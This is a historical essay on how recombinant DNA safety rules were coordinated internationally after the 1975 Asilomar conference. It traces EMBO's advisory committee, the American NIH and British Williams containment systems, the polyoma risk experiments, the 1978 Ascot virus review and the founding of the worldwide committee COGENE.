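# International coordination of recombinant DNA rules after Asilomar: EMBO, COGENE and national regulation, 1974–1990

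## The Asilomar rules and how EMBO became involved, 1971–1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. The technique dates from the early 1970s, and it worried some of the people who had developed it. In February 1975 an international group of scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to work out how to do such experiments safely. Their recommendations had no legal force, so each country had to decide whether to copy them, adapt them or write its own. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) and, from 1976, a worldwide committee of scientists known as COGENE tried to keep those decisions roughly consistent. EMBO started earlier, partly because its members had been arguing about the hazards since 1971.

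### Cutting, joining and copying

Restriction enzymes, which bacteria make, cut DNA at particular short sequences. Some of them leave a few unpaired bases at each cut end. These "sticky" ends let a fragment from a toad pair with a fragment from a bacterium if the same enzyme cut both. A biologist can therefore open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria often carry besides their chromosome), insert a foreign fragment, close the ring and put it back into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the fragment too. Biologists call this cloning, and they call the plasmid a vector. Bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can also serve as vectors.

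Most early work used K12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces it to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease. The worry was therefore that a modified bacterium might escape the laboratory, perhaps inside a worker, and pass its new gene to other bacteria.

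Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned the kind of experiment that alarmed people. He wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a phage that grows in *E. coli*. In the summer of 1971 he described the work at a school that EMBO and NATO ran at Erice in Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes his memory of about eighty people drinking beer until midnight and debating the hazards. That autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. In September 1972, participants at an EMBO workshop near Basel spent another evening on the subject.

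Two European discussions came before the June 1973 conference in New Hampshire where the story usually starts. At the conference, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The audience voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

### The Berg letter

The committee published its answer in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading:

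- Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 covered linking DNA from tumour viruses, or from any other animal virus, to a plasmid or to other viral DNA that could copy itself. Bacteria might then carry the viral genes into human populations and possibly raise the incidence of cancer.

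The pause did not cover ordinary animal DNA, but the signatories wanted researchers to think hard before cloning it, because many animal cells share sequences with one class of tumour virus. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and devise guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

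They wrote that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause might lead scientists to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". This is hard to verify for a voluntary pause, especially in industry. Brenner (1974) pointed out in a September letter to Berg that drug companies could keep their plans secret and that the work needed no massive technology. He added that even if the major countries agreed on measures, a company could find an "off-shore" haven.

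### A private club and its public money

All eleven signatories worked in the United States. European biologists who wanted a collective reply had an organisation to hand, though a peculiar one.

EMBO was a private association founded in 1964 by leading molecular biologists, who chose its members themselves. It ran fellowships, courses and workshops, and campaigned for a central European laboratory, to close the gap with the United States and slow the emigration of scientists there. In 1969 twelve Western European governments signed a treaty creating the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC), an intergovernmental body. The EMBC approved and funded the scientific programme that EMBO drew up, and let EMBO administer it without interference. EMBO's control of this money depended on the governments continuing to renew it.

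The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) was a third body, with its own treaty and council of member states. It came into legal existence in July 1974, the same month as the Berg letter, when its main building in Heidelberg had not yet been built. The three bodies had many people in common. John Kendrew, a British crystallographer, was EMBO's secretary general and became EMBL's first director-general, and many of the scientists whom governments sent to the EMBC were EMBO members.

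EMBO also had a reason to look useful just then, since it needed the governments to renew its funding for 1975–1980.

### The "closed shop"

EMBO's members heard about the Berg letter before it was published. Two of its signatories outlined it in talks, Daniel Nathans at an EMBO workshop in Ghent in May 1974 and David Baltimore a few days later at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Charles Weissmann of Zurich and Lennart Philipson of Uppsala, both members of EMBO's council, heard Baltimore. Both hoped to use the new technique. On 7 June they wrote to Kendrew with a group of fellow EMBO members (ten, by Cassata and de Chadarevian's count, though they list nine). They asked EMBO to consider safety recommendations urgently and, in the same sentence, requested "special risk laboratories", perhaps in Heidelberg.

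The second request shows another concern, that a pause would most disadvantage those who had not yet started. Weissmann told an interviewer in 1975 that someone had accused the Americans of setting up a "closed shop". The accusation was that they had their first results and would probably carry on exploring them while a moratorium kept everybody else out. Weissmann added that this might be right or wrong. His remark is good evidence that the suspicion was circulating in Europe, but it doesn't show that anyone in America had such a plan.

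Kendrew was slow to respond. He had spent more than ten years negotiating for a laboratory devoted mainly to the structure of molecules. In July he told Weissmann that the proposed work would need extra government money and would mean "an unacceptable distortion" of the laboratory's purposes. By then Weissmann was complaining that a fairly small group of colleagues had "banned" experiments of great scientific interest.

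The letter's publication and Britain's quick decision to appoint a working party under Lord Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, changed Kendrew's position. On 19 July he offered Berg EMBO's help with the international meeting. When the organisers met in September, they discussed foreign participation first and decided to add two Europeans to their committee: Sydney Brenner, the Cambridge molecular biologist, and Niels Jerne, who chaired EMBO's council. Berg told Brenner that he "desperately" needed more members, particularly from Europe, and that non-Americans had to help write the recommendations if the conference was to count as international. Brenner accepted, but Jerne took no active part and eventually resigned, leaving one European on a committee of five.

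Berg did not want official delegations. Ashby (1974) agreed, advising him in a letter that November to choose people on their personal qualifications. Kendrew still arranged something close to a delegation by proposing that EMBO pay for about half a dozen people whom he and Berg both thought suitable. In December the EMBC voted roughly $6,000 for this. The money itself mattered little, since American funds covered many of the other foreign guests. Kendrew valued the vote because it involved Western European governments in the conference for the first time and meant that somebody would have to report back to them.

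In January 1975 EMBO's council picked five people to attend the Asilomar conference: Weissmann, Philipson, the British geneticist Walter Bodmer, Hans Georg Zachau of Munich and John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary. It also put them on an ad hoc committee with Brenner, Kenneth Murray of Edinburgh and François Gros of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Weissmann chaired the committee, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *Recombinant DNA (rDNA) Committee, 1974-1980*, a catalogue entry for Kendrew's papers.

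### Asilomar's recommendations

Ashby's working party published its report that same month. According to the government's summary in Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament, the working party wanted the research to continue under rigorous safeguards because the likely benefits were great. It proposed an agreed code of practice, a central advisory service and proper training, and thought a statutory system of control would be unreasonably difficult to introduce. Ashby had told Berg in November that his group relied on two methods, the traditional containment of dangerous germs and what he called "disarming the bug".

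The Asilomar conference, held from 24 to 27 February, reached similar conclusions. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Thirty-five were European scientists, more than half of them EMBO members.

On the last morning, Brenner proposed a show of hands on the statement that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority supported it. At noon, only four or five people opposed the full provisional statement, including Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute.

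The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends matching the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. *Physical containment* means barriers around the organism, from laboratory coats to air locks. *Biological containment* means using bacterial hosts too fastidious to survive in nature, with vectors that cannot move to other hosts. The organisers thought that such hosts and vectors could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, though most of them did not yet exist in early 1975.

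The Asilomar statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The NIH guidelines of 1976 converted these, with some changes of detail, into four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and these labels came into lasting international use.

| Grade | Asilomar's term | The laboratory | Work that Asilomar placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal risk | Ordinary open benches and good practice | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
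| P2 | Low risk | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms |
| P3 | Moderate risk | Separate from public areas, air flowing inwards, open vessels only inside cabinets | DNA from animal viruses, and from mammals and birds |
| P4 | High risk | An isolated building or zone with air locks, showers on leaving, enclosed cabinets, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological disruption |

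Researchers could use less of one kind of containment if they used more of the other. With the vectors available in 1975, for example, they needed a moderate-risk laboratory to work with well-characterised pieces of DNA from a virus that does not cause cancer. Once safer vectors became available, they could do the same work in a low-risk laboratory.

The conference still wanted to put off three kinds of experiment altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

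Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the grading was not very firm, since estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted strict standards at the start and regular revision afterwards. They also hoped that countries would match risks to precautions consistently, but they named nobody to ensure this. They urged scientists to use the statement as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes.

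### Reporting to the governments

Tooze and some of the other EMBO delegates wrote their first report on the last day. In the official version, sent to the EMBC's member governments on 3 July 1975, the delegates recommended that European scientists use the Ashby and Asilomar reports together as interim rules. This was workable because both reports relied on the same two kinds of containment, and it spared the smaller countries from writing their own rules in a hurry. The delegates also proposed that EMBO set up a standing committee for the "elaboration, co-ordination, surveillance and review of safety precautions" in Western Europe.

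"Surveillance" was a strong word for EMBO, a private association, to use about its own role. Some governments already had national committees or were considering them, while others, including Italy and Denmark, had no such plans. The British delegation said it would support the new committee if the committee had detailed instructions to cooperate with national bodies, kept to "operational and technical aspects", and left regulation and legislation to governments. Ethics and social responsibility would go to a study group at the European Science Foundation (ESF), a new association of national research councils and academies. The EMBC agreed unanimously on these terms and provided the money.

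Britain's condition makes sense because its government was planning its own system and had little reason to let EMBO set up another above it. According to Hansard, the education secretary told Parliament a month later that a new working party under Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, would draft a central code of practice and reconsider firmer controls.

Weissmann and Philipson also secured a promise of the laboratory they wanted. The delegates asked for a top-containment facility at EMBL, and Kendrew, who had resisted the idea a year earlier, now proposed a separate hut of about 400 square metres, costing some $690,000. Putting the facility inside the main building would have delayed construction by at least a year.

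The standing committee consisted of the ad hoc committee members who had gone to Asilomar, plus the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson. Anderson was not an EMBO member and had been among the conference's rudest critics. According to Fredrickson, he had made one panel of experts at Asilomar admit, by a show of hands, how little experience they had with germs that cause epidemics. EMBO accepted the criticism, and in November and December 1975 Anderson taught six molecular biologists, including Weissmann, to handle pathogens safely at a course in London.

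EMBO's council approved the terms of reference for its Standing Advisory Committee on Recombinant DNA on 17 January 1976. The committee was to advise governments, organisations and individual scientists on technical questions when they asked. It would also arrange training, collect national laws and guidelines, and keep in close touch with the ESF and other international bodies. It had no regulatory or legislative functions.

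Its members had a stake in the outcome. Tooze recalls in EMBO's own account that many of the people involved wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments, and he and members of the council feared that unwarranted alarm would lead to rules that made research almost impossible. The council also interpreted the technical mandate broadly, telling the committee to take "a very active role in the discussion of guidelines" and, in particular, to consider whether the American guidelines would suit Europe.

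## EMBO's advisory committee and the loosening of the rules, 1976–1980

EMBO's new committee first met on 14 and 15 February 1976, at a hotel beside Heathrow Airport in London. An NIH committee had spent 1975 drafting American guidelines, and Brenner and Tooze had attended its final drafting session in La Jolla, California, in December. Tooze then sent his colleagues a summary of the draft and told them that many of the smaller European countries expected EMBO to say whether the American rules would suit Europe.

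The committee decided to back the American draft rules rather than a separate European code, except in Britain, which was writing its own scheme. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the committee's main reason was that nobody had solid evidence about the hazards, so a European code would rest on the same conjectures as the American one. The members thought the American draft was at least internally consistent, though weak on implementation, and could become the basis for an international code of practice. In a passage that appears only in the draft minutes, Zachau doubted that European countries could arrive at substantially different rules.

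### A ceiling on the American rules

The committee also stated that the NIH guidelines were "the upper limit of stringency necessary", citing the lack of evidence. This is an odd argument for an upper limit, since a lack of evidence could equally mean that the rules were too lax.

The NIH took a different approach from EMBO's committee, which had already ruled out changing the rules in one direction. Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) explains that the drafters kept Asilomar's strict starting point and would change containment only when they had substantial new information. In principle, that information could have led to stricter or looser rules.

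On 18 February Weissmann sent the minutes to DeWitt Stetten, the NIH deputy director who chaired the drafting committee. He warned that EMBO would consider "any further tightening" unwarranted and called for urgent experiments to measure the hazards.

In April the science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence over the American draft as a kind of "veto power". EMBO could advise European governments not to follow the NIH's rules, which might leave American laboratories under stricter rules than their competitors, but it could not block the NIH's decisions. That summer, critics of the research quoted Wade's article at public hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as proof that Europeans were shaping American safety rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian agree that EMBO influenced the final draft, but they don't identify any rule that the NIH softened or dropped because of it, so "veto"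 is probably too strong.

### Two sets of rules

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Later that summer the British working party under Robert Williams published its own proposals, the Williams Report, so European countries had two models to choose from.

The American system worked like a table. A researcher looked up the source of the foreign DNA and found a required grade of laboratory, P1 to P4, together with a required grade of biological containment. For work in *E. coli* K12 there were three biological grades:

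- EK1 meant ordinary K12 with vectors that do not readily move to other bacteria.
- EK2 meant a specially weakened combination of host and vector. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in a hundred million copies of a marker gene on the vector survived outside special laboratory conditions.
- EK3 meant an EK2 system that had passed further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

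Singer reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. The guidelines also temporarily banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

The British proposals left much more to judgement. A national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), would consider experiments case by case.

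| | NIH guidelines | Williams Report |
|---|---|---|
| Physical containment | Four grades, P1 to P4 | Stricter than the American standards |
| Biological containment | Three detailed grades for K12, with the NIH director certifying EK2 and EK3 systems | Less detailed |
| How a researcher learns what is required | From a published classification of experiments | From case-by-case advice |
| Who advises nationally | A committee made up almost entirely of scientists | GMAG, with scientists, representatives of other laboratory staff and members of the public |
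| Inside the laboratory | Compulsory training and emergency plans | Much responsibility for local safety committees, and more emphasis on selecting and training staff |

The two national bodies differed sharply in membership. In July 1976 the American committee had fourteen members, and only Emmette Redford, a professor of public affairs in Texas, came from outside science and medicine. The committee included no laboratory technicians, although they would be among the first people exposed in an accident.

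Russell (1984), in *The International Politics and Operational Control of Potentially Dangerous Technology*, surveyed thirty-two countries and found that many adapted the American or British safeguards. To copy Britain's GMAG, a small country would have had to find people to sit on it, whereas a ministry could adopt the American classification almost unchanged. This may be one reason EMBO's committee had liked the NIH draft.

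### EMBO loses to the ESF

The ESF and the EMBC's member governments asked EMBO's committee to compare the two systems. It compared them in detail at its second meeting, in September 1976, and left each country free to choose. This was a retreat from February, when it had wanted Western Europe outside Britain to adopt the American rules.

The ESF was less neutral. In the autumn, its own committee on recombinant DNA, under Povl Riis of the University of Copenhagen, recommended the Williams Report for Europe. The committee also proposed a European coordinating committee under the ESF, on which EMBO would sit alongside national bodies and representatives of medical and agricultural research.

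A few weeks later Arthur Rörsch, the EMBC's secretary general, suggested making EMBO's committee the chief European advisory body instead. The British delegation objected. It called the committee a "repository of scientific and technological wisdom" but wanted the ESF to do the coordinating. The EMBC put off any change to the committee's terms of reference, and in January 1977 the ESF created its Liaison Committee for Recombinant DNA Research. EMBO, the NIH and the Canadian Medical Research Council had representatives on it, and EMBO's committee became its technical adviser.

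EMBO lost the title but kept a good deal of influence, because its people were already members of most of the other committees:

- Tooze and Zachau sat on the ESF committee that Riis chaired.
- Anderson and Brenner sat on the Advisory Committee on Medical Research of the World Health Organization (WHO).
- Murray and Tooze sat on COGENE, the worldwide committee that the International Council of Scientific Unions created in October 1976. Kendrew was a senior officer of the council itself.

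Many members also advised their own governments. This overlap let information travel quickly, but it makes agreement between these bodies less impressive than it looks, because some of the same people sat on more than one of them. Nor did the overlap guarantee agreement, since Riis's committee preferred the British model even with Tooze and Zachau on it.

National authorities also brought specific cases to EMBO's committee. The first came from the Netherlands in April 1976 and concerned an experiment that Richard Flavell of the University of Amsterdam had designed. Tooze warned his colleagues that their credibility, at least among the Dutch, would depend on how they answered.

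### The polyoma experiments

At the Heathrow meeting the committee had also planned its own experiment, with Anderson, Murray and Weissmann in charge. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours. The Berg letter had asked scientists not to clone the DNA of such viruses, in case bacteria carried it into people. With polyoma, researchers could test a limited version of that worry, namely whether the DNA of a tumour virus still causes infection after it is joined to a plasmid or a phage.

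Polyoma's DNA is a ring. To insert it into a plasmid, a biologist cuts the ring open, and the plasmid's DNA then separates the two cut ends. A mouse cell that takes up the combined molecule has to remove the viral DNA and close the ring again before it can make new virus. This should happen less often than infection by the intact ring, but only a measurement could show by how much.

The original plan was to introduce the recombinant plasmid into mice, attached to its vector and inside *E. coli*. In 1979, Mike Fried of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and his colleagues published results in *Nature* from mouse cells in culture. They had joined polyoma DNA to plasmid or phage DNA, exposed the cells to these molecules, and compared the rate of infection with that for polyoma DNA alone. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, none of the recombinants was as infective as the viral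 DNA itself, and most were significantly less so.

The work took two years. The team needed GMAG's approval for its protocol and help from the microbiological research establishment at Porton Down, a British defence site. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975, describes the same difficulty more broadly in his memoir, complaining that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them.

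Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, led a parallel project using live mice. Their team reported in *Science* in 1979 that mice did not catch polyoma from eating bacteria that carried its DNA, but some became infected when the researchers injected them with phage material containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end. An uninterrupted viral sequence runs across the join, so a cell can more easily release a working ring of viral DNA.

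Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* at the end of 1979 whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks. The experiments had not, because polyoma infection is a reasonable test of whether cloned viral DNA might spread a viral disease, but it doesn't test whether a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance could pass from K12 to other gut bacteria, which was the other danger in the Berg letter.

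On that question, the case for relaxing the rules depended on the K12 strain itself. By 1977 specialists in infectious disease broadly agreed that K12 could not colonise a normal intestine and that a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease. Singer had already noted in her summary of the original rules that K12 does not usually establish itself in the bowel, though it survives the journey through it. She added that it could in principle pass a plasmid to resident bacteria on the way. The available data suggested that this would be rare with suitable plasmids, but she acknowledged that some relevant information was missing.

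### From Paris to Ascot

In November 1977 EMBO's committee used the new agreement about K12 to recommend much looser containment, especially for K12. It singled out the American rules on cloning viral DNA as too strict and asked for an international group of virologists to review them.

By December, France's control commission had drafted guidelines with containment conditions close to those EMBO recommended. The commission and EMBO's committee both approved an experiment by Pierre Tiollais and Lennart Philipson, who was a member of the EMBO committee. They wanted to clone fragments of adenovirus DNA using a host and vector developed at the Pasteur Institute. They could do this in a P3 laboratory, while the same kind of work in the United States required P4, the sealed maximum-security grade.

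The NIH received the French draft before it held public hearings on its own rules in mid-December. Tooze went to Washington to present EMBO's criticisms and proposed a joint review of the rules for animal viruses. The *New York Times* reported a British guest's remark that European researchers were already doing work that American ones could not, because the US rules required elaborate laboratories that were not yet available.

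The joint review took place six weeks later, from 27 to 29 January 1978, at Ascot, near London. Tooze organised it with Martin and Rowe, who were running the American polyoma experiments. Virologists came from the United States and six European countries. GMAG received no official invitation, although the meeting was in England.

The virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the infectious virus or its nucleic acid, and in most cases less dangerous. Laboratories already handled many of these viruses under ordinary precautions, so it made little sense to require much stricter containment for a fragment of one. The participants recommended much lower containment for cloning DNA from most viruses.

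This is a good argument, and it needed little new data. But it assumes that bacteria carrying viral DNA would not expose people to that DNA by a route the virus itself never takes. The evidence on K12 made such a route unlikely.

In May the ESF's liaison committee endorsed the Ascot conclusions. *Nature* reported from that meeting that the NIH was trying to mislead the Europeans about its coming revision. Tooze called the article "stupid and destructive" and told the ESF's president that the NIH had been more forthcoming than virtually any European GMAG. The ESF's secretary general sent *Nature* a letter of complaint, which the journal published in July.

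The revised NIH guidelines came out in December 1978 and included the Ascot recommendations with a few changes. They also moved the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions. EMBO's committee met the same month and endorsed the guidelines as the new framework for Western Europe.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, thinks the delay in revising the first rules was a bigger fault than their strictness, as he writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year but included no clear procedure for changing them, so proposals to revise them could look like attempts to break them.

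### The containment laboratory in Heidelberg

In July 1975 the council of EMBL's member states agreed to the idea of a high-containment building, despite British doubts. Britain offered Porton Down instead, but most delegates did not want to start a programme in this field at a defence establishment. By November, when the council approved the project, Kendrew's planned building had grown from 400 square metres to 700, including 200 for medium- and high-risk laboratories. Construction and furniture would cost about $2 million, and running the building about $1 million a year. The finance committee promised to find the money within the existing budget.

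Builders finished EMBL's containment hut in November 1977, the month EMBO's committee recommended relaxing the rules. EMBL hired a safety officer, Hotse Bartlema, partly to reassure an increasingly worried local press, and P3 work began at the start of 1979 with the agreement of the German safety commission. By then many member states had built their own P3 laboratories, and Germany was lowering its requirements. By November 1980 EMBL had received no requests to work at P4. The council still kept some P4 capacity for countries that had no P4 laboratories or did not want them.

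Weissmann and Philipson had asked for EMBL's containment facility in 1974 for dangerous experiments, but it came to be used for ordinary ones. Kenneth Murray, of EMBO's committee, ran it. By the end of 1979 recombinant DNA research had brought twelve postdoctoral fellows, four students and thirteen visitors to EMBL, and in 1981 Kendrew described the facility as probably the most crowded part of the laboratory.

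### Why the rules loosened

Most of the scientists involved said they adjusted the rules because they had learned more. They had taken precautions against conjectured dangers, and the evidence on K12 and viral DNA turned out to be reassuring.

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, disagrees. Her history of the American and British controls concludes that social interests settled the matter, rather than the solution of technical problems. These interests include those of governments, multinational companies and genetic engineering firms as well as scientists. Critics at the time made a more personal argument. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that some researchers' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so their balance of benefits and risks could differ from that of most working people.

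The dates partly support Wright. EMBO's committee called the American rules a ceiling in February 1976, before it had run any tests. The polyoma results appeared in 1979, after the NIH had relaxed its guidelines. The committee had heard progress reports by then, but the published experiment can't have prompted the change. The committee also openly cited competition, arguing that stricter rules in Europe than in the United States would put European molecular biologists "at a disadvantage".

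EMBO also had an institutional interest in the committee. In January 1977 Rörsch told EMBO's council that national research budgets were shrinking, and suggested giving the recombinant DNA committee more weight to help secure the organization's future. EMBO's 1978 request for its next round of government funding cited the committee as an example of useful expertise, and the governments agreed to renew.

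Still, scientists' interest in looser rules does not make the safety evidence wrong. The polyoma tests could have embarrassed the committee and seriously weakened the Ascot argument, but the recombinant molecules were no more infective than the virus's own DNA. The people who wanted looser rules seem to have been largely right about work with K12, though they reached that view partly because they wanted to get on with their experiments. Competition explains the hurry and why nobody in EMBO pressed for tighter rules while the evidence was thin, but it explains much less about why the relaxation lasted.

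Wright's account is more convincing about who took part. Russell found that scientists were well organised internationally and generally kept the dominant voice despite the political controversy. Virologists settled the virus rules at Ascot without GMAG, the only national board discussed here that reserved seats for laboratory staff and the public. The organisers did not convene a wider group, though one might have reached the same conclusion.

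In January 1980 EMBO's council decided that the committee should be "moth-balled" rather than dissolved, because nobody could entirely predict what would happen next. The committee met once more, in Geneva on 17 February. It called for "a radical simplification" of the rules that would separate the vast majority of experiments, with insignificant risks, from the very few for which a scientific case for concern could still be made.

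## COGENE, the worldwide scientific committee, 1976–1991

EMBO's committee advised Western European governments and negotiated with the NIH, but it had no standing in the Soviet Union, Japan or India. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) had members in all three countries. Scientists founded it in 1919 under another name. By 1977 its members were 18 international unions, each for a discipline such as biochemistry, and 64 national members, usually academies of sciences. ICSU was non-governmental and had organised large joint projects such as the International Geophysical Year.

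ICSU could set up a scientific committee on a subject that mattered to several disciplines. Its rules required that at least three unions have a major interest in the subject and that the work be long-term. The Committee on Space Research was one example.

John Kendrew became ICSU's secretary general at about the time of the Berg letter, while also running EMBO. He told Russell in an interview that he had "really stimulated" ICSU to set up a worldwide group. He and Paul Berg had discussed the idea before Asilomar. Berg preferred ICSU to the World Health Organization, which he considered too bureaucratic, and a WHO official who wanted to attend Asilomar was not invited.

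In September 1975 ICSU appointed an ad hoc committee under William Whelan, a biochemist at the University of Miami. The committee met in Heidelberg on 1 and 2 July 1976 and unanimously recommended a permanent body. Kenneth Murray also told the meeting about Sydney Brenner's idea that a single laboratory would cut up all the DNA of a mouse or a human, clone the pieces and give them to anyone who needed them. Fewer people would then have to repeat a possibly risky experiment. The ad hoc committee put a version of this idea into its draft constitution, but the permanent committee's published objectives do not include it.

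ICSU's General Assembly met in Washington in October 1976 and voted unanimously to create the Committee on Genetic Experimentation, or COGENE. *Research Monitored*, La Vergne's article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported the decision that month. COGENE first met in Paris in May 1977, which probably explains why some accounts give 1977 as its starting date.

### Purposes, members and money

COGENE's *General report*, which covers 1989 to 1991, gives four original purposes:

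- to review and share information about the benefits of the research, safeguards and containment facilities;
- to consider what might happen to health and the environment if organisms made with recombinant DNA spread;
- to encourage training and international exchange;
- to provide a forum where national, regional and international bodies could communicate.

COGENE could therefore send out questionnaires, hold meetings, teach and advise, but it could not license or inspect a laboratory or make a government adopt a rule. The ad hoc committee had wanted it to help with "establishing and harmonising national guidelines". The objectives that Whelan circulated in March 1977 mention only "appropriate and generally agreed safeguards", without specifying who was to secure the agreement.

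COGENE started with fourteen members. The unions for biochemistry, biological sciences, chemistry, immunology, nutrition, pharmacology and biophysics appointed one each, and ICSU chose the other seven. Five members worked in the United States, two in Britain, two in France, and one each in the Soviet Union, Japan, India, Switzerland and West Germany. Whelan was chairman and John Tooze of EMBO was secretary. UNESCO, the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization sent observers.

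The ad hoc committee had estimated that the full programme would cost about $170,000 a year. Around 1990 COGENE's annual budget was $20,000, less than an eighth of that estimate even before adjusting for inflation. Its activities cost well over its budget, and it relied on co-sponsors to pay the difference.

### Whelan's case for an international committee

Whelan explained COGENE to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 31 March 1977, before COGENE's first meeting. He did not work on recombinant DNA. He admitted that ICSU was a latecomer and that the field did not suffer "from lack of committees to examine it".

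He argued that another was needed because Americans were treating the hazards almost entirely as a domestic problem. The citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, understandably worried about organisms escaping from Harvard. But if the research really was dangerous, an American ban would achieve little while the same work went on "in Canada, or Mexico, or Albania". The methods were public and the equipment was fairly simple, so anyone who ignored the NIH's list of banned experiments, or had never heard of it, could carry them out.

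Whelan said that these problems called for "international agreement and regulation", and he hoped the United States would press for common sanctions against misuse. COGENE had no means of providing these, but he could offer more modest help, including a panel of experts to plan experiments on the hazards and meetings where companies could state their problems openly. Some companies feared that competitors in other countries would take more risks to win patents. Ray Thornton, the subcommittee's chairman, was worried about research in general and asked the NIH's director whether most of it might move to the countries with the lowest standards.

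On industry, Whelan thought legislators should neither give in to companies' pressure nor rush through laws that might prove too restrictive.

### The working groups

At the Paris meeting in May 1977, COGENE set up three working groups, on national guidelines, training and risk assessment. It added a fourth, on benefits, in 1978.

Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had worked with Herbert Boyer on the early plasmid experiments, led the group on guidelines. It sent a questionnaire to all of ICSU's member states to analyse and compare their rules. This was much wider than EMBO's 1976 comparison of the American and British systems. COGENE dates the group's report to March 1979, but Russell, who calls it valuable, dates it to 1980. The group may have presented its findings at COGENE's third meeting, in March 1979, and issued the final version later.

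Anna Marie Skalka, of the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology in New Jersey, led the group on risk. Her most influential contribution was one of the first two accounts of a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease considered whether anyone could turn *E. coli* K12 into a dangerous germ. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, sent the other account to the NIH's director. Both reported unanimous agreement that inserting random pieces of animal or plant DNA into K12 would almost certainly not make it cause an epidemic. According to Russell, the two accounts quickly attracted wide attention and helped people who wanted looser rules. Sheldon Krimsky, a critic of the research who later sat on the NIH's advisory committee, questioned the accuracy of Gorbach's account.

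In 1978 Skalka's group went further, concluding that "no risk unique to recombinant DNA research has been identified". This conclusion described what people had found so far and did not address how thoroughly anyone had looked. In 1979 the group still thought its work should continue.

### The conference at Wye

COGENE and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held a conference at Wye College in Kent from 1 to 4 April 1979. The published proceedings, *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation* (Morgan and Whelan, 1979), give the attendance as 150 people from more than thirty nations, but Russell counts 143.

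Most of the participants were scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter and in 1979 wanted governments to push DNA research "as fast as our national and corporate treasuries can permit". Mike Fried and Malcolm Martin, who had worked on the European and American polyoma experiments, also came. So did the head of the NIH's recombinant DNA office, British health and safety officials, and Thornton. At least a dozen companies sent people, including Eli Lilly, Merck, ICI and the American biotechnology firm Cetus. Several participants came from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Few came from developing countries, though the University of Ghana and a Malaysian plantation company were represented.

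The organisers wanted a "cool, uncharged atmosphere", and they chose Wye partly because it was quiet. Their letter to participants gave the impression that no journalists would attend. After a writer for *New Scientist* asked to come, they invited three members of the Association of British Science Writers, on condition that the journalists sent no reports during the meeting. The organisers dropped this condition only the day before the sessions began. By then *Nature* had warned that people might conclude, "perhaps quite wrongly", that the scientists had something to hide.

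ICSU's planners had wanted the committee to foster informed public opinion, so this was a poor start. But the organisers had always intended to publish the proceedings quickly, and they recorded every session and gave the tapes to an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with free access. Russell blames political naivety more than a deliberate cover-up, which seems fair.

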